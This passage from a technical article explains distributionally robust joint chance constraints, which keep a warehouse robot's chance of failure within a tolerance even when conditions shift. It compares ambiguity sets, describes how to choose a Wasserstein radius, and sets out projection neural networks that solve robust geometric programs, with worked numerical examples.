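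They tested theirs on a transport problem in which five factories had to meet demand at every distribution center at once with at least 90% probability. The table gives median results for 50 distribution centers and a time limit of one hour. For cases not solved in that time, it gives the optimality gap, which is an upper bound on how far the best solution found is from the optimum.

| Samples N | Ordinary chance constraint | Smallest radius (0.001) | Nine larger radii |
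|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.8 s | 166.5 s | 0.2–0.3 s |
| 100 | 1,293 s | unsolved, gap 0.8% | 5.4–20.3 s |
| 150 | unsolved, gap 0.4% | unsolved, gap 3.0% | 189–325 s |

A tiny radius makes the problem harder to solve than the ordinary, non-robust one. A larger radius makes it much easier, because the optimizer has fewer combinations of runs that it could allow to violate the constraints, and the set of permitted decisions becomes closer to convex. Adding samples still makes the problem slower to solve.

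The robust solutions also performed better on new data. In a version with 20 distribution centers and a two-minute time limit, the ordinary method missed the 10% target by a wide margin when it had fewer than 800 samples. The robust method, with a radius chosen by cross-validation, stayed close to the target and typically raised costs by less than 2%.

### Uncertain coefficients

In the transport problem, random demand only sets thresholds, which is called *right-hand-side uncertainty*. In a portfolio, random returns multiply the amounts invested, which is called *left-hand-side uncertainty*. Doubling an investment doubles the loss from a given fall in returns, so the denominator in the distance formula now also depends on the decision. For a single limit, Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann remove the denominator by rescaling t and the sᵢ. When several limits have different denominators, one rescaling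 can't remove them all.

*Strong Formulations for Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Programs with Left-Hand Side Uncertainty* (Ho-Nguyen, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2021) studies joint constraints in which all limits share the same denominator. Solvers begin by letting the binary variables take fractional values. Even with a shared denominator, this relaxed problem gives little information about the real one if the constant M is large. With right-hand-side uncertainty, each limit ranks the runs in the same order for every decision, so sorting them once gives a much smaller M that still works. With uncertain coefficients, the order changes with the decision, and computing the best constants can take N² linear programs.

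A decision that is safe over the whole ball must also be safe under the nominal distribution, so at most εN of the recorded runs may fail. Ho-Nguyen and colleagues add inequalities based on this fact and use them to reduce M. On portfolio problems with 500 or 1,000 samples, the earlier formulations solved no instance within an hour, while the new one solved most within a couple of minutes. On the harder resource-planning problems, the earlier formulation solved 25 of 200 instances and left gaps of over 90% on those with 300 samples. The new one solved 98, and its largest remaining gap was 14%.

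### When the problem is convex

The yes-or-no choices arise because the nominal distribution consists of separate points. Shen and Jiang replace it with a smooth distribution and identify two convex cases. One is a joint constraint with right-hand-side uncertainty and a *log-concave* center, a class that includes normal, exponential and uniform distributions. They also give an algorithm for this case that converges to the best solution if another solver can handle the ordinary chance constraint at each step.

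The other is a single linear limit with uncertain coefficients, a normal center and a tolerance of at most 50%, where distance is measured in standard deviations. The robust constraint then has the same form as the mean-covariance condition, with a safety factor of

**c = min over 0 < ε′ < ε of (ρ + φ(z_ε) − φ(z_ε′)) / (ε − ε′)**

Here ρ is the radius in standard deviations, φ is the standard normal density, and z_ε is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. The factor does not depend on the decision, so a one-dimensional search can find it in advance.

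When clearance has a standard deviation of 5 cm and the tolerance is 5%, the factor is 1.64 at radius zero, 2.41 at 0.1 cm and 5.26 at 0.8 cm. Above about 0.57 cm it exceeds 4.36, the factor that suffices for every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, so knowing the shape of the center distribution helps only at smaller radii.

### Faster approximations

The usual convex approximation again uses CVaR. Over a Wasserstein ball, it amounts to replacing each distance with a *signed* distance, which is negative for failed runs. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann say this credits the opponent with "fictitious transportation profits". With suitable scalings of the limits, there are no such profits and the approximation is exact if no recorded run fails under the best decision or if ε is at most 1/N.

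Otherwise the approximation can be much too strict. In the example with three failed runs, suppose each missed its limit by 10 cm. The five smallest signed distances are then −10, −10, −10, 14 and 16 cm, which add up to zero. The approximation would therefore reject the robot at every positive radius, although the exact test accepts it up to a radius of 0.3 cm.

For mean-covariance sets, CVaR with well-chosen scalings is never worse than the sum rule. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann show with two examples that this ranking does not always hold for Wasserstein balls. In the first, one limit is violated with acceptably low probability but by a large amount. The CVaR approximation then has no solution, while the sum rule becomes exact if that limit gets almost the whole tolerance. In the second, two limits always fail together, with a probability between ε/2 and ε. Any split of the tolerance gives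 at least one of them too small a share, so the sum rule has no solution, while CVaR is exact. Both results hold with near certainty as the sample grows and the radius shrinks to zero.

Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened and Faster Linear Approximation to Joint Chance Constraints with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, speed up the CVaR approach for right-hand-side uncertainty. For each limit, their method keeps detailed constraints only for the εN worst runs and covers the rest with one inequality. With N = 100 runs, a tolerance of ε = 5% and two limits, this leaves 13 constraints instead of about 200. They prove that the result is never stricter than the standard CVaR approximation.

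Tests of the method used the problem of deciding which power stations to switch on, which is large even without uncertainty. The method found a good solution 3.8 times faster on average than the strengthened exact formulation, and up to ten times faster, although it was 12% slower in one setting. Its costs were at most 0.65% higher. The largest increases occurred with a higher tolerance, many samples and a small radius, when the optimizer can let several runs violate the limits. The approximation therefore loses little for safety limits with small tolerances.

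### When the margin is not linear

Apart from a few extensions, all the solution methods above assume that the margins are linear in the random vector. The sorted-distance calculation does not need this assumption. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Hota, Cherukuri and Lygeros, 2018) proves the equivalent CVaR form for any continuous constraint function that grows no faster than distance, such as a bounded function.

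The distance is the smallest change in ξ that breaks a limit. If the margin is linear in ξ, computing this distance takes one division. Otherwise, it requires solving a separate optimization problem for each run. If the margin is a convex function of ξ, the outcomes that break the limit form a convex set, and finding the nearest one is manageable. If the margin is concave, the unsafe outcomes surround a convex safe region, and there may be many locally nearest points to compare.

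Optimizing the decision as well is harder still. Gu and Wang (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Programming with Wasserstein Metric*, consider margins that are convex in ξ and concave in the decision. Their exact formulation is not convex, and for joint constraints the CVaR approximation is biconvex. They derive a convex relaxation of it, but show that the relaxation is exact only for a single limit. Shen and Jiang's convexity result for smooth centers extends to some nonlinear limits, but only ones that are jointly concave in the decision and the random vector.

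A deep network generally satisfies none of these conditions. The example avoided this problem by measuring the radius in margins, which the test runs record directly. If ξ contains causes such as floor friction and lighting, the distance is the smallest change in conditions that would make the robot fail. A search may miss that change, and it would then overstate the distance and understate the worst-case violation probability. If the robot's five smallest distances were really 4 cm shorter than the search found, they would average 14 cm instead of 18 cm. The largest passing radius would then be 0.7 cm, so the robot that seemed to pass at 0.8 cm would fail.

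## Choosing how much shift the set must cover

The robot passes at a radius of 0.8 cm and fails at 1 cm, so somebody has to justify the number. The radius has to cover two gaps: sampling error, which separates the 100 recorded runs from the distribution that produced them, and the real change between that distribution and the one the robot meets in use. Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality, so a radius of

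**r = r_sampling + r_shift**

is large enough if each part covers its own gap. More test runs shrink r_sampling but do nothing for r_shift. Some methods use a single radius for both, as *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) does.

### Sampling error

Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved bounds on how far N independent samples are likely to lie from their source. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, turns such a bound into a radius. For d > 2 random quantities with light tails and a large enough N, the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β if

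**r_sampling = ( log(c₁/β) / (c₂N) )^(1/d)**

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and tails of the distribution. β is the probability that the set built from the test data excludes the distribution they were drawn from, and is separate from the tolerance ε. *Feasibility Analysis and Regularity Characterization of Distributionally Robust Safe Stabilizing Controllers* (2023) sets the radius for a safe controller this way, accounting only for sampling error.

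The radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of runs and d is the number of random quantities. Halving it therefore takes 2ᵈ times as many runs, which is 8 times as many for three quantities and about 1,000 times as many for ten. With 1,000 quantities, about the number of pixels in a tiny image, going from 100 runs to a million only lowers N^(−1/d) from 0.995 to 0.986. *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) gives explicit constants that stay finite as the dimension grows, but the rate still worsens.

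A better proof can't improve this rate. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, explain that the empirical distribution of data spread over d dimensions converges at exactly N^(−1/d), and that the lower bound holds for any N points, wherever they are placed. Here d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. If the robot's camera images vary mainly with its position and the lighting, the rate depends on those few factors and not on the number of pixels.

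Sampling error is a problem for the robot even when the radius refers only to margins. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least the difference between their means. With 100 runs and a standard deviation of 5 cm, the measured mean clearance differs from the true mean by 0.98 cm or more in about 5% of tests. A ball that contains the true distribution with 95% confidence therefore needs a radius of at least 0.98 cm. The robot passes only for radii up to 0.9 cm, so it fails even with no allowance for a change of conditions. With 10,000 runs, the minimum radius would be about 0.1 cm.

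### Ways around the slow rate

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) points out that a guarantee can hold even if the ball does not contain the true distribution. For the one quantity of interest, the worst-case value over the ball only has to be at least as bad as the true value.

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, obtains a radius of order 1/√N, apart from logarithmic factors, for a general class of losses. When the radius is small, the worst-case average loss is roughly the sample average plus the radius times a measure of how steeply the loss changes with the data. The same steepness limits how much the sample average is likely to differ from the true average, so a radius of order 1/√N covers the error up to a remainder of order 1/N.

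*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) removes the remainder and covers deep networks, including those whose activation functions have sharp corners. The guarantee assumes that the data lie in a compact (roughly, bounded) region and that the loss is continuous. The radius must exceed α/√N, where α includes a complexity term proportional to the square root of the number of weights. If that term equaled 1,000 for a network with a million weights, and the loss never exceeded 1, α would be at least 48,000. Getting the radius down to 1 would then take more than two billion runs. The rate no longer depends on the dimension of the data, but α can be too large for the guarantee to be practical for a large network.

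A chance constraint also does not fit the continuity assumption, because the violation indicator jumps from 0 to 1 when a margin turns negative. One remedy is to replace the indicator with a ramp that equals 1 for negative margins and falls to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to 5 cm. The average of the ramp is never below the violation probability, so an upper bound on the average also bounds that probability. The drawback is that near misses count as partial violations.

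Another option is to change the distance. Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the *maximum mean discrepancy*, the largest difference between two distributions' averages over a class of smooth test functions. High dimension affects this distance less, but it may barely reflect a sharp change that those functions smooth over.

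Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023) prove in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* that their version of these guarantees can also cover a change of distribution at test time. In Le and Malick's version, the worst case around the sample at radius r is at least the worst case around the true distribution at radius r − α/√N, provided r is not too large. The α/√N accounts for sampling error, and the rest of the radius can cover shift. For a finished policy, the operator can also bound the nominal violation probability directly from a fresh test sample, in any dimension.

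### Real changes of conditions

Test data cannot determine r_shift. Suppose one future warehouse is identical to the test site and another has much smoother floors. Any formula that uses only the 100 runs at the test site gives the same radius for both. Cross-validation has the same limitation, because splitting the runs at random compares the test site with itself. The operator needs information about other conditions or has to make an assumption.

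*Past shifts* are the most direct evidence. Suppose the operator has moved robots to T new sites before and has estimated how far the distribution moved each time. If the next site is *exchangeable* with those, meaning that it could equally well have come anywhere in the sequence, its shift is equally likely to take any rank among the T + 1. A radius equal to the k-th smallest past shift, with

**k = ⌈(T + 1)(1 − β)⌉**

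then covers the next shift with probability at least 1 − β. (The brackets mean rounding up.) This is the simplest case of *split conformal calibration*, which Guo applies to the radius. At 95% confidence, it takes at least 19 earlier sites to get a finite radius, and with exactly 19 the radius is the largest shift so far. The operator only has estimates of these shifts, but the guarantee survives if the estimates err upward. Sampling noise does tend to push an estimated distance up.

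The coverage of calibrated balls depends heavily on the exchangeability assumption. Guo tested them on simulated tasks with a target of 95%, using an approximate distance. When each ball was centered on a learned model's prediction and new tasks resembled the old ones, the balls contained the true distribution in 94.7% of tasks. With a deliberately wrong prediction model, coverage was 19.4%. Balls centered on plain data did better, at 95.3% and 68.9% respectively. In a separate sequence of 1,500 time points with an abrupt change, a fixed rule covered only 59.3% of the points. An adaptive rule covered 94.9%, but it needed 123 observations after the change to recover. A business can often tolerate such a delay, but a robot near people may hurt someone before the rule recovers.

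*Held-out sites or periods* can give a smaller radius because the operator checks the bound itself, not the distance between distributions. The operator builds the ball from one warehouse and finds the smallest radius whose worst-case violation rate is at least the rate observed in another. Suppose 3 of 100 runs fail in the second warehouse. If the three smallest distances among 100 runs in the first warehouse were 14, 16 and 18 cm, their sum divided by 100 gives a sufficient radius of 0.48 cm. This radius would be enough even if every stopping reserve in the second warehouse were 10 cm shorter, which would put the two distributions at least 10 cm apart. Guo proves that such a radius is never larger than the one needed to contain the distribution, but it is specific to the task, so a retrained policy needs a new check.

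*Expert limits* help when nobody has data on other sites. If an engineer is confident that worn tires would shorten the stopping reserve by at most 10 cm in at most 5% of runs, the shift is at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 cm.

When the direction of a change is known, moving the center of the ball is better than enlarging it. In the earlier example where stopping reserve was always 10 cm more than clearance, a floor that shortens every stopping reserve by 10 cm makes the two margins equal. The smaller margin in each run stays the same, so the robot still passes up to a radius of 0.9 cm around the corrected data, but it would fail over a 10 cm ball around the original data.

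An operator who can't justify any particular radius can report the largest radius at which the policy passes, and let others judge whether real shifts are smaller.

### What each set can contain

The type of set matters as much as its size. Suppose 5 of the 100 test runs were on a wet floor and none were on ice.

| Ambiguity set | Can it include ice? | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler ball | No, it only reweights recorded cases | How much the probabilities change |
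| Total variation ball | Yes, in at most a share δ of runs | The share of probability that moves |
| Wasserstein ball | Yes, but the further ice is from the recorded cases, the rarer it must be | Average distance moved |
| Mean-covariance set | Yes, if the mean and covariance still fit | The stated moments |

Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann consider the restriction to recorded cases a serious weakness when there are many random quantities and few data, because the data will miss many possible cases. If the nominal distribution is a smooth curve fitted to the runs, a Kullback–Leibler ball can include unrecorded cases, but only those to which the curve gives some probability. Moment sets have the opposite weakness of admitting implausible distributions, such as the two-valued worst case for clearance.

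A divergence ball suits a new mixture of familiar situations, such as more night shifts or more wet days. Doubling the share of wet floors from 5% to 10%, with everything else kept in proportion, gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.021. A Wasserstein ball suits familiar situations that all change slightly, as when a floor wears down. The mean-covariance set suits operators who trust their estimates of the mean and covariance but not the shape of the distribution.

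### Why a divergence ball amounts to a smaller tolerance

A divergence ball has a simple effect on a chance constraint. Let p be the probability of breaking any limit under the nominal distribution, and q the probability of the same event under another distribution in the ball.

*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In a ball of radius δ, q is therefore at most p + δ. An opponent can reach this value by moving a share δ of the probability from safe outcomes to an unsafe one. The worst case is p + δ (or 1, if that is smaller), so the robust constraint holds exactly when

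**p ≤ ε − δ**

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of a distribution Q from the nominal distribution P₀ is the average of log(Q/P₀) under Q. The proof has three steps:

1. Sort all outcomes into two groups, "violation" and "safe". Merging outcomes never increases the divergence, because x log x is a convex function. Every distribution in a ball of radius ρ therefore satisfies D(q, p) ≤ ρ, where **D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))**.
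2. For 0 < p < 1, the opponent can reach any q that meets this condition. Multiplying the probability of every violating outcome by q/p, and of every safe outcome by (1 − q)/(1 − p), gives a distribution whose divergence is exactly D(q, p).
3. The worst case is thus the largest q with D(q, p) ≤ ρ. It depends on the policy only through p, and it rises with p. It stays at or below ε exactly when p ≤ ε′, where ε′ is the number below ε that solves D(ε, ε′) = ρ.

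Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann credit the Kullback–Leibler result to Hu and Hong. The proof does not depend on the number of limits, so the result also covers joint constraints.

| | Total variation 0.02 | Kullback–Leibler 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| A nominal violation rate of 0.1% can rise to | 2.1% | 1.24% |
| A 5% tolerance becomes | 3% | 1.78% |
| A 1% tolerance becomes | impossible to meet | 0.053% |

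Kullback–Leibler and total variation radii are on different scales. At a radius of 0.02, a 50% event can rise to almost 60% under Kullback–Leibler but only to 52% under total variation.

The equivalence is convenient for training because any method that can enforce an ordinary joint chance constraint can enforce this robust version by using a smaller ε. But it also means that the worst case over the ball doesn't depend on how close the safe runs came to failing. A policy that normally clears people by 30 cm and one that clears them by a millimeter have the same worst case if their nominal violation rates are equal, even though they might perform very differently after a small change in the floor.

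### Distance for images, trajectories and text

A Wasserstein ball does use those near misses, but how well it uses them depends on the distance that defines it. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the distance assigned between outcomes determines which ones an algorithm treats as similar. They suggest the distance between joint positions for a robot arm, the length of the shortest passable route for navigation, and distance in a learned embedding for complex observations. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a network uses to represent an input.

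A safety guarantee needs a distance that limits how fast the margin can fall. If the margin falls by at most L per unit of distance, a run with margin m is at least m/L away from the unsafe set. With L = 3 cm per unit, a run with a margin of 18 cm is at least 6 units away. If L is actually 9 cm per unit, the run may be only 2 units away, and a certificate that assumes 6 units is wrong.

Images easily violate such limits. Moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel but may not affect the danger, while a child's hand at the edge of the picture changes few pixels and matters a great deal. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) does provide certified bounds for image models of any architecture. It randomly transforms each input when the model runs and bounds the accuracy for every shift within a Wasserstein radius. The guarantee covers classification, but a robot's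 margins also depend on what it does after classifying the image.

For trajectories, the order of states also matters. A common shortcut treats a run as an unordered collection of the states it passed through, but Zhu and colleagues point out that this discards the timing. A robot that brakes before a crossing can then look nearly identical to one that brakes just after it. Comparing states at matching times, or adding the time to each state, restores some of this information.

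A single word can reverse the risk of a text input. "Delete the backups" and "do not delete the backups" share most of their words, and an embedding trained to capture topic may place them close together. The distance between embeddings is then a poor measure of the difference in danger. A developer can test an embedding by collecting pairs of inputs that it places close together and measuring how much the safety margins differ within each pair. If the differences are large, the developer needs another distance, but small differences in a sample do not prove that a value of L holds for every input.

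Where possible, it is safer to define the distance over margins or physical causes, as in the robot example.

### Shifts that the ball may miss

An ambiguity set can cover some attacks in which an adversary chooses the inputs. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives guarantees for adversarial examples and other corruptions, as long as the test distribution stays within a stated budget. However, an average distance describes an attacker poorly, because someone who finds one sticker that blinds the robot can use it on every run.

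The best response is to limit the change in *each* run. If an attacker can reduce the robot's margins by at most η in any run, a run can fail only if its distance to the unsafe set is at most η. The six smallest distances were 14, 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 cm, so at most five of the recorded runs can fail for any η below 24 cm. This limit is far larger than the average change of 0.9 cm that the robot could withstand, because the attacker can no longer leave some runs unchanged in order to change others more. The operator still has to enforce the limit, for example by controlling who can alter markings or send commands, and search for attacks within it.

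**New kinds of task.** If the site starts using the robot for open containers of acid, the old margins don't even measure the relevant danger. Enlarging the ball does not help, because no margin in the test data records a spill. The operator can instead keep a list of approved tasks, test each one separately, and make the robot stop when it doesn't recognize a situation. No detector catches everything, so the calculation should allow for a share s of unfamiliar runs and assume that all of them fail. If the worst case for familiar runs is 4.5%, the total is at most

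**(1 − s) × 4.5% + s**

which stays within the 5% tolerance as long as s is at most about 0.52%. The operator then has to justify an estimate of how often the detector misses, which is difficult but more concrete than a distance to an unknown task.

A policy can itself cause shift by changing how people behave. People who learn that the robot always stops for them may start to step in front of it, and a safer policy might encourage this. Tests done before people form the habit cannot show it. If the reaction is predictable, the model should include it. The random quantities can include how boldly people respond to a cautious robot, so that changing the policy changes their behavior within each simulated run.

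Otherwise the operator can make small changes and test again after each one. If earlier updates of similar size each moved the distribution of margins by at most 0.3 cm, the operator can reasonably reserve 0.3 cm of the radius for the next update, then center a new ball on fresh runs. This assumes that people react to the next update much as they did to earlier ones, and that the fresh runs come late enough to show that reaction. Habits can take months to form, so the operator has to keep measuring after the update appears to have passed.

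## Solving the robust problem with a projection neural network

After choosing an ambiguity set, the designer still has to find the best decision that satisfies the constraint. Valli and colleagues do this by running a system of differential equations until it settles. Their ambiguity sets restrict either the mean and covariance or the mean and support. The paper does not cover Wasserstein balls.

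### From circuits to projection networks

The method descends from *"Neural" Computation of Decisions in Optimization Problems* (Hopfield and Tank, 1985), which describes a network built as an electrical circuit of amplifiers connected by resistors. From any starting voltages, the circuit settles in a state where a quantity called its energy can fall no further. The designer calculates the resistor values from the problem to be solved, so that low energy corresponds to a good solution. Nothing in the circuit is learned from data.

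They simulated such a circuit, with 100 amplifiers, on the traveling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With 10 cities, 16 of 20 random starts ended in a valid tour, and about half of the starts reached one of the two shortest tours out of 181,440. The rules for a valid tour entered the energy only as penalties, and the penalty weights were a compromise between valid tours and short ones. The circuit also could not leave a *local minimum*, a state that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall.

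*Simple 'Neural' Optimization Networks* (1986) described a similar circuit for linear programs. Later designs replaced the fixed penalty weights with multipliers that change as the network runs. *A projection neural network and its application to constrained optimization problems* (2002) proved that one such network converges under several sets of conditions. A *projection* moves a value to the nearest permitted value. Multipliers must not be negative, so the projection replaces negative ones with zero.

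Tassouli and Lisser applied the idea to joint chance constraints with normally distributed coefficients in *A neural network approach to solve geometric programs with joint probabilistic constraints* (2023). They dropped the normality assumption for linear constraints in *A Neurodynamic Duplex for Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2024). *A dynamical neural network approach for distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process* (2023) covers decisions made over time.

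### The geometric program and its change of variables

Valli and colleagues study *geometric programs*. In these problems, the cost and the limits are sums of terms, and each term is a positive coefficient times powers of positive variables. Their first example is an open box for carrying grain, with length x₁, width x₂ and height x₃. To maximize its volume, they minimize 1/(x₁x₂x₃), subject to two limits:

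- Walls: (2x₁x₃ + 2x₂x₃)/A_wall ≤ 1
- Floor: x₁x₂/A_floor ≤ 1

The permitted areas A_wall and A_floor are random, and both limits must hold together with probability at least 1 − ε.

These limits are not convex in the dimensions. Suppose the floor area may be at most 2 m². Floors of 4 × 0.5 m and 0.5 × 4 m both meet the limit, but the floor halfway between them, 2.25 × 2.25 m, has an area of 5.06 m². Substituting rᵢ = log xᵢ makes the limits convex, because the floor area becomes exp(r₁ + r₂), a convex function of r₁ and r₂. The point halfway between the same two floors is now 1.41 × 1.41 m, with an area of exactly 2 m².

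The robust problem also has to choose each limit's share εᵢ of the tolerance, under the product rule for independent limits or the sum rule for dependent ones. The logarithm turns the product rule into a sum, so it suits that rule as well. Whether the whole problem becomes convex depends on the set and the rule:

| Ambiguity set | Independent limits | Dependent limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and covariance | Convex if no covariance is negative | Convex if no covariance is negative and ε ≤ 50% |
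| Mean and nonnegative support | Convex | Biconvex as formulated |

A negative covariance would put a minus sign in front of an exponential, and the sum might not be convex. The 50% condition arises because the logarithm of the squared safety factor, log((1 − εᵢ)/εᵢ), is convex in the share εᵢ only when εᵢ is at most one half.

### The two differential equations

Let z contain the decision and any shares, let f(z) be the cost, and write every limit as gᵢ(z) ≤ 0. Each limit has a multiplier λᵢ. For the convex versions, the network is

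**κ dz/dt = −[ ∇f(z) + Σ ∇gᵢ(z) · (λᵢ + gᵢ(z))₊ ]**

**κ dλᵢ/dt = −λᵢ + (λᵢ + gᵢ(z))₊**

Here (·)₊ is the projection that replaces negative numbers with zero, ∇ is the gradient, and κ sets the speed. The first equation moves the decision toward lower cost and away from limits whose multipliers are positive. The second raises a multiplier while the decision violates its limit and lowers the multiplier toward zero while the decision is strictly within it.

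The system is at equilibrium when both right-hand sides are zero. The second is zero exactly when λᵢ ≥ 0, gᵢ ≤ 0, and at least one of the two equals zero. The first is then zero when the gradient of the objective and the constraint gradients, weighted by λᵢ, sum to zero. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, so every equilibrium is a KKT point, which in a convex problem is an optimal solution.

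A small example shows the equations at work. Minimize x² subject to x ≥ 1, which means g(x) = 1 − x. With κ = 1, the equations become

**dx/dt = −2x + (λ + 1 − x)₊  and  dλ/dt = −λ + (λ + 1 − x)₊**

At rest, the two equations give λ = 2x. If λ were zero, x would also be zero, which would break the limit and make λ start to rise. So λ is positive, which requires x = 1 and therefore λ = 2. The multiplier λ is the rate at which the minimum of x² would rise if the limit became stricter. For example, moving the limit from 1 to 1.01 raises the minimum by about 0.02.

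Start at x = 0 and λ = 0, where the limit is broken. Both variables initially rise at a rate of 1. After a step of 0.1, both equal 0.1, and the rates are −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 for x and −0.1 + 1 = 0.9 for λ. Another such step gives x = 0.18 and λ = 0.19. Solving the equations exactly gives this path:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.486 | 0.661 | 0.893 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
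| λ | 0 | 0.699 | 1.117 | 1.719 | 1.958 | 1.999 |

The decision violates the limit until the end of the run, so stopping early can give an unsafe answer. A fixed penalty would never reach the limit. For instance, minimizing x² + 10(1 − x)² gives x = 0.909, because the penalty vanishes at the limit, x = 1, where the cost x² still falls as x decreases.

### Where the proof uses convexity

A *Lyapunov function* is a quantity that cannot rise as a system moves, like the energy in Hopfield and Tank's circuit. For the example, half the squared distance from the resting point will do. Let u = x − 1 and v = λ − 2. While λ + 1 − x is positive, as it is throughout this run, the equations become du/dt = −3u + v and dv/dt = −u. Then

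**d/dt ½(u² + v²) = u(−3u + v) + v(−u) = −3u²**

The uv terms cancel, so the distance never grows. It can stop shrinking only when u = 0, but then du/dt = v, so x moves again unless v is also zero. The system can therefore stay only at x = 1, λ = 2.

The factor 3 is the sum of 2 and 1. The 2 is the curvature of x², and the 1 comes from the constraint term in the first equation. Convexity ensures that the curvature is not negative.

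Minimizing −1.5x² for x between 0 and 1 shows what happens without convexity. The best solution, x = 1 with a multiplier of 3, is still a resting point. But the curvature is now −3, and the same calculation near that point gives a rate of +2u², so the network moves away from the solution unless it starts exactly there.

Valli and colleagues use the same argument for the general case, adding the system's squared speed to the distance. The interactions between decision and multipliers again cancel, leaving the curvature of the cost, the curvature of the active constraints, and squared terms that cannot make the sum increase. If f and every gᵢ are convex, the sum cannot increase from any starting point. To show that the system also converges, they cite the earlier proof by Tassouli and Lisser.

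Xia and Wang (2004), in *A recurrent neural network for nonlinear convex optimization subject to nonlinear inequality constraints*, had stricter requirements for a related network. Either the cost or all the constraints had to be *strictly* convex, meaning curved in every direction. The box problem meets neither condition, because its cost does not depend on the shares and one of its constraints on the shares is linear. The convergence claim for the box therefore depends on the newer proof.

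These networks can also solve some nonconvex problems. *A novel recurrent neural network for solving nonlinear optimization problems with inequality constraints* requires only the Lagrangian to be convex. The Lagrangian is the cost plus the limits weighted by their multipliers, so a strongly curved limit can compensate for a nonconvex cost. For nonconvex problems that change over time, *On the Regularization of Primal-Dual Dynamics in Time-Dependent Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) gives guarantees only near a path of KKT points along which the Lagrangian is locally convex.

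Convergence can also be slow. In *On convergence rate of projection neural networks*, Xia and Feng prove that the error of such a network shrinks exponentially if a certain matrix of derivatives is positive definite, and prove a weaker result if it is only semidefinite. A smaller κ speeds up the equations, but on an ordinary computer the solver must then take correspondingly shorter time steps, so this saves little time.

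### Two networks and random restarts

When the limits are dependent and the set fixes only the mean and the nonnegative support, the constraints contain products (1 − εᵢ) · exp(−aᵢ), where aᵢ is an auxiliary variable. These products are biconvex in εᵢ and aᵢ, so the Lyapunov argument no longer applies. *Disciplined Biconvex Programming* (2025) notes that very little is known in general about whether solutions to biconvex problems are optimal. The usual heuristic is *alternate convex search*, the kind of alternation that Zymler and colleagues used for their scalings.

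Valli and colleagues instead use a *duplex*, a pair of projection networks that solve the same problem at different speeds. In one, the decision moves ten times faster than the shares and multipliers, and in the other it moves ten times slower. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Run both networks until they settle.
2. Keep the better result if it improves on the best one so far.
3. Choose new starting points by *particle swarm optimization*. Each starting point keeps some of its previous motion and moves by random amounts toward its own best result and the best result overall.
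4. If the starting points have bunched together, change them at random. This is called *mutation*.

The theorem about a single two-speed network guarantees little. It assumes that the corresponding one-speed network settles, and concludes that the two-speed network reaches a *partial optimum*, which by their definition means that no other decision has a lower cost for the same shares. But every split of the tolerance, however poor, has a best decision, and that decision is a partial optimum. The theorem therefore does not rule out a box that is much too small because the floor received almost the whole tolerance.

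The claim of a global optimum comes from a lemma about random search. If the algorithm is certain to try every region of permitted solutions eventually, and always keeps the best result, then that result converges to the global optimum as the number of tries goes to infinity. The lemma does not involve the differential equations, and it would also hold for an algorithm that guessed solutions at random and ran no network.

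The networks can make each try more productive, since a start anywhere in a large region may lead to the same good solution. If 1% of starts lead to the global optimum, 100 independent restarts have a 37% chance of missing it, and 1,000 restarts have a 0.004% chance. But nobody knows the percentage in advance. If a start had to lie within a particular tenth of the range of each of 20 variables to reach the optimum, a uniform random start would have a 10⁻²⁰ chance of doing so.

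The proof also has a gap. The lemma requires that the chances of hitting a region add up to infinity over all restarts. Valli and colleagues show only that the possible starting points together cover the permitted region. If the chance of hitting a region were 1/4 on the first restart, 1/8 on the second, and so on, every restart could hit it, but the chance of ever hitting it would be at most 1/2. Their mutations do become smaller, by a factor of about 150 over a run, and happen only when the starting points have bunched together. Mutations that kept a fixed chance of reaching every region would close the gap.

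Huang, Liu and colleagues take the same approach in *Two-timescale projection neural networks in collaborative neurodynamic approaches to global optimization*. They prove that one two-speed network converges to a local optimum, and use several to search for the global one. *Cardinality-constrained Portfolio Selection via Two-timescale Duplex Neurodynamic Optimization* likewise uses particle swarm restarts to escape local optima. If a proof of optimality is needed, branch-and-bound methods can provide one for biconvex problems by dividing the search region and discarding parts that cannot contain the optimum.

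For this particular ambiguity set, neither the duplex nor branch-and-bound is necessary. Each limit requires a nonnegative random total to stay at or below 1. If only the mean mᵢ of that total is known, its worst-case probability of exceeding 1 is mᵢ itself, for any mean up to 1 (Markov's inequality). Limit i therefore needs a share of at least mᵢ, and a suitable split exists exactly when

**m₁ + … + mₙ ≤ ε**

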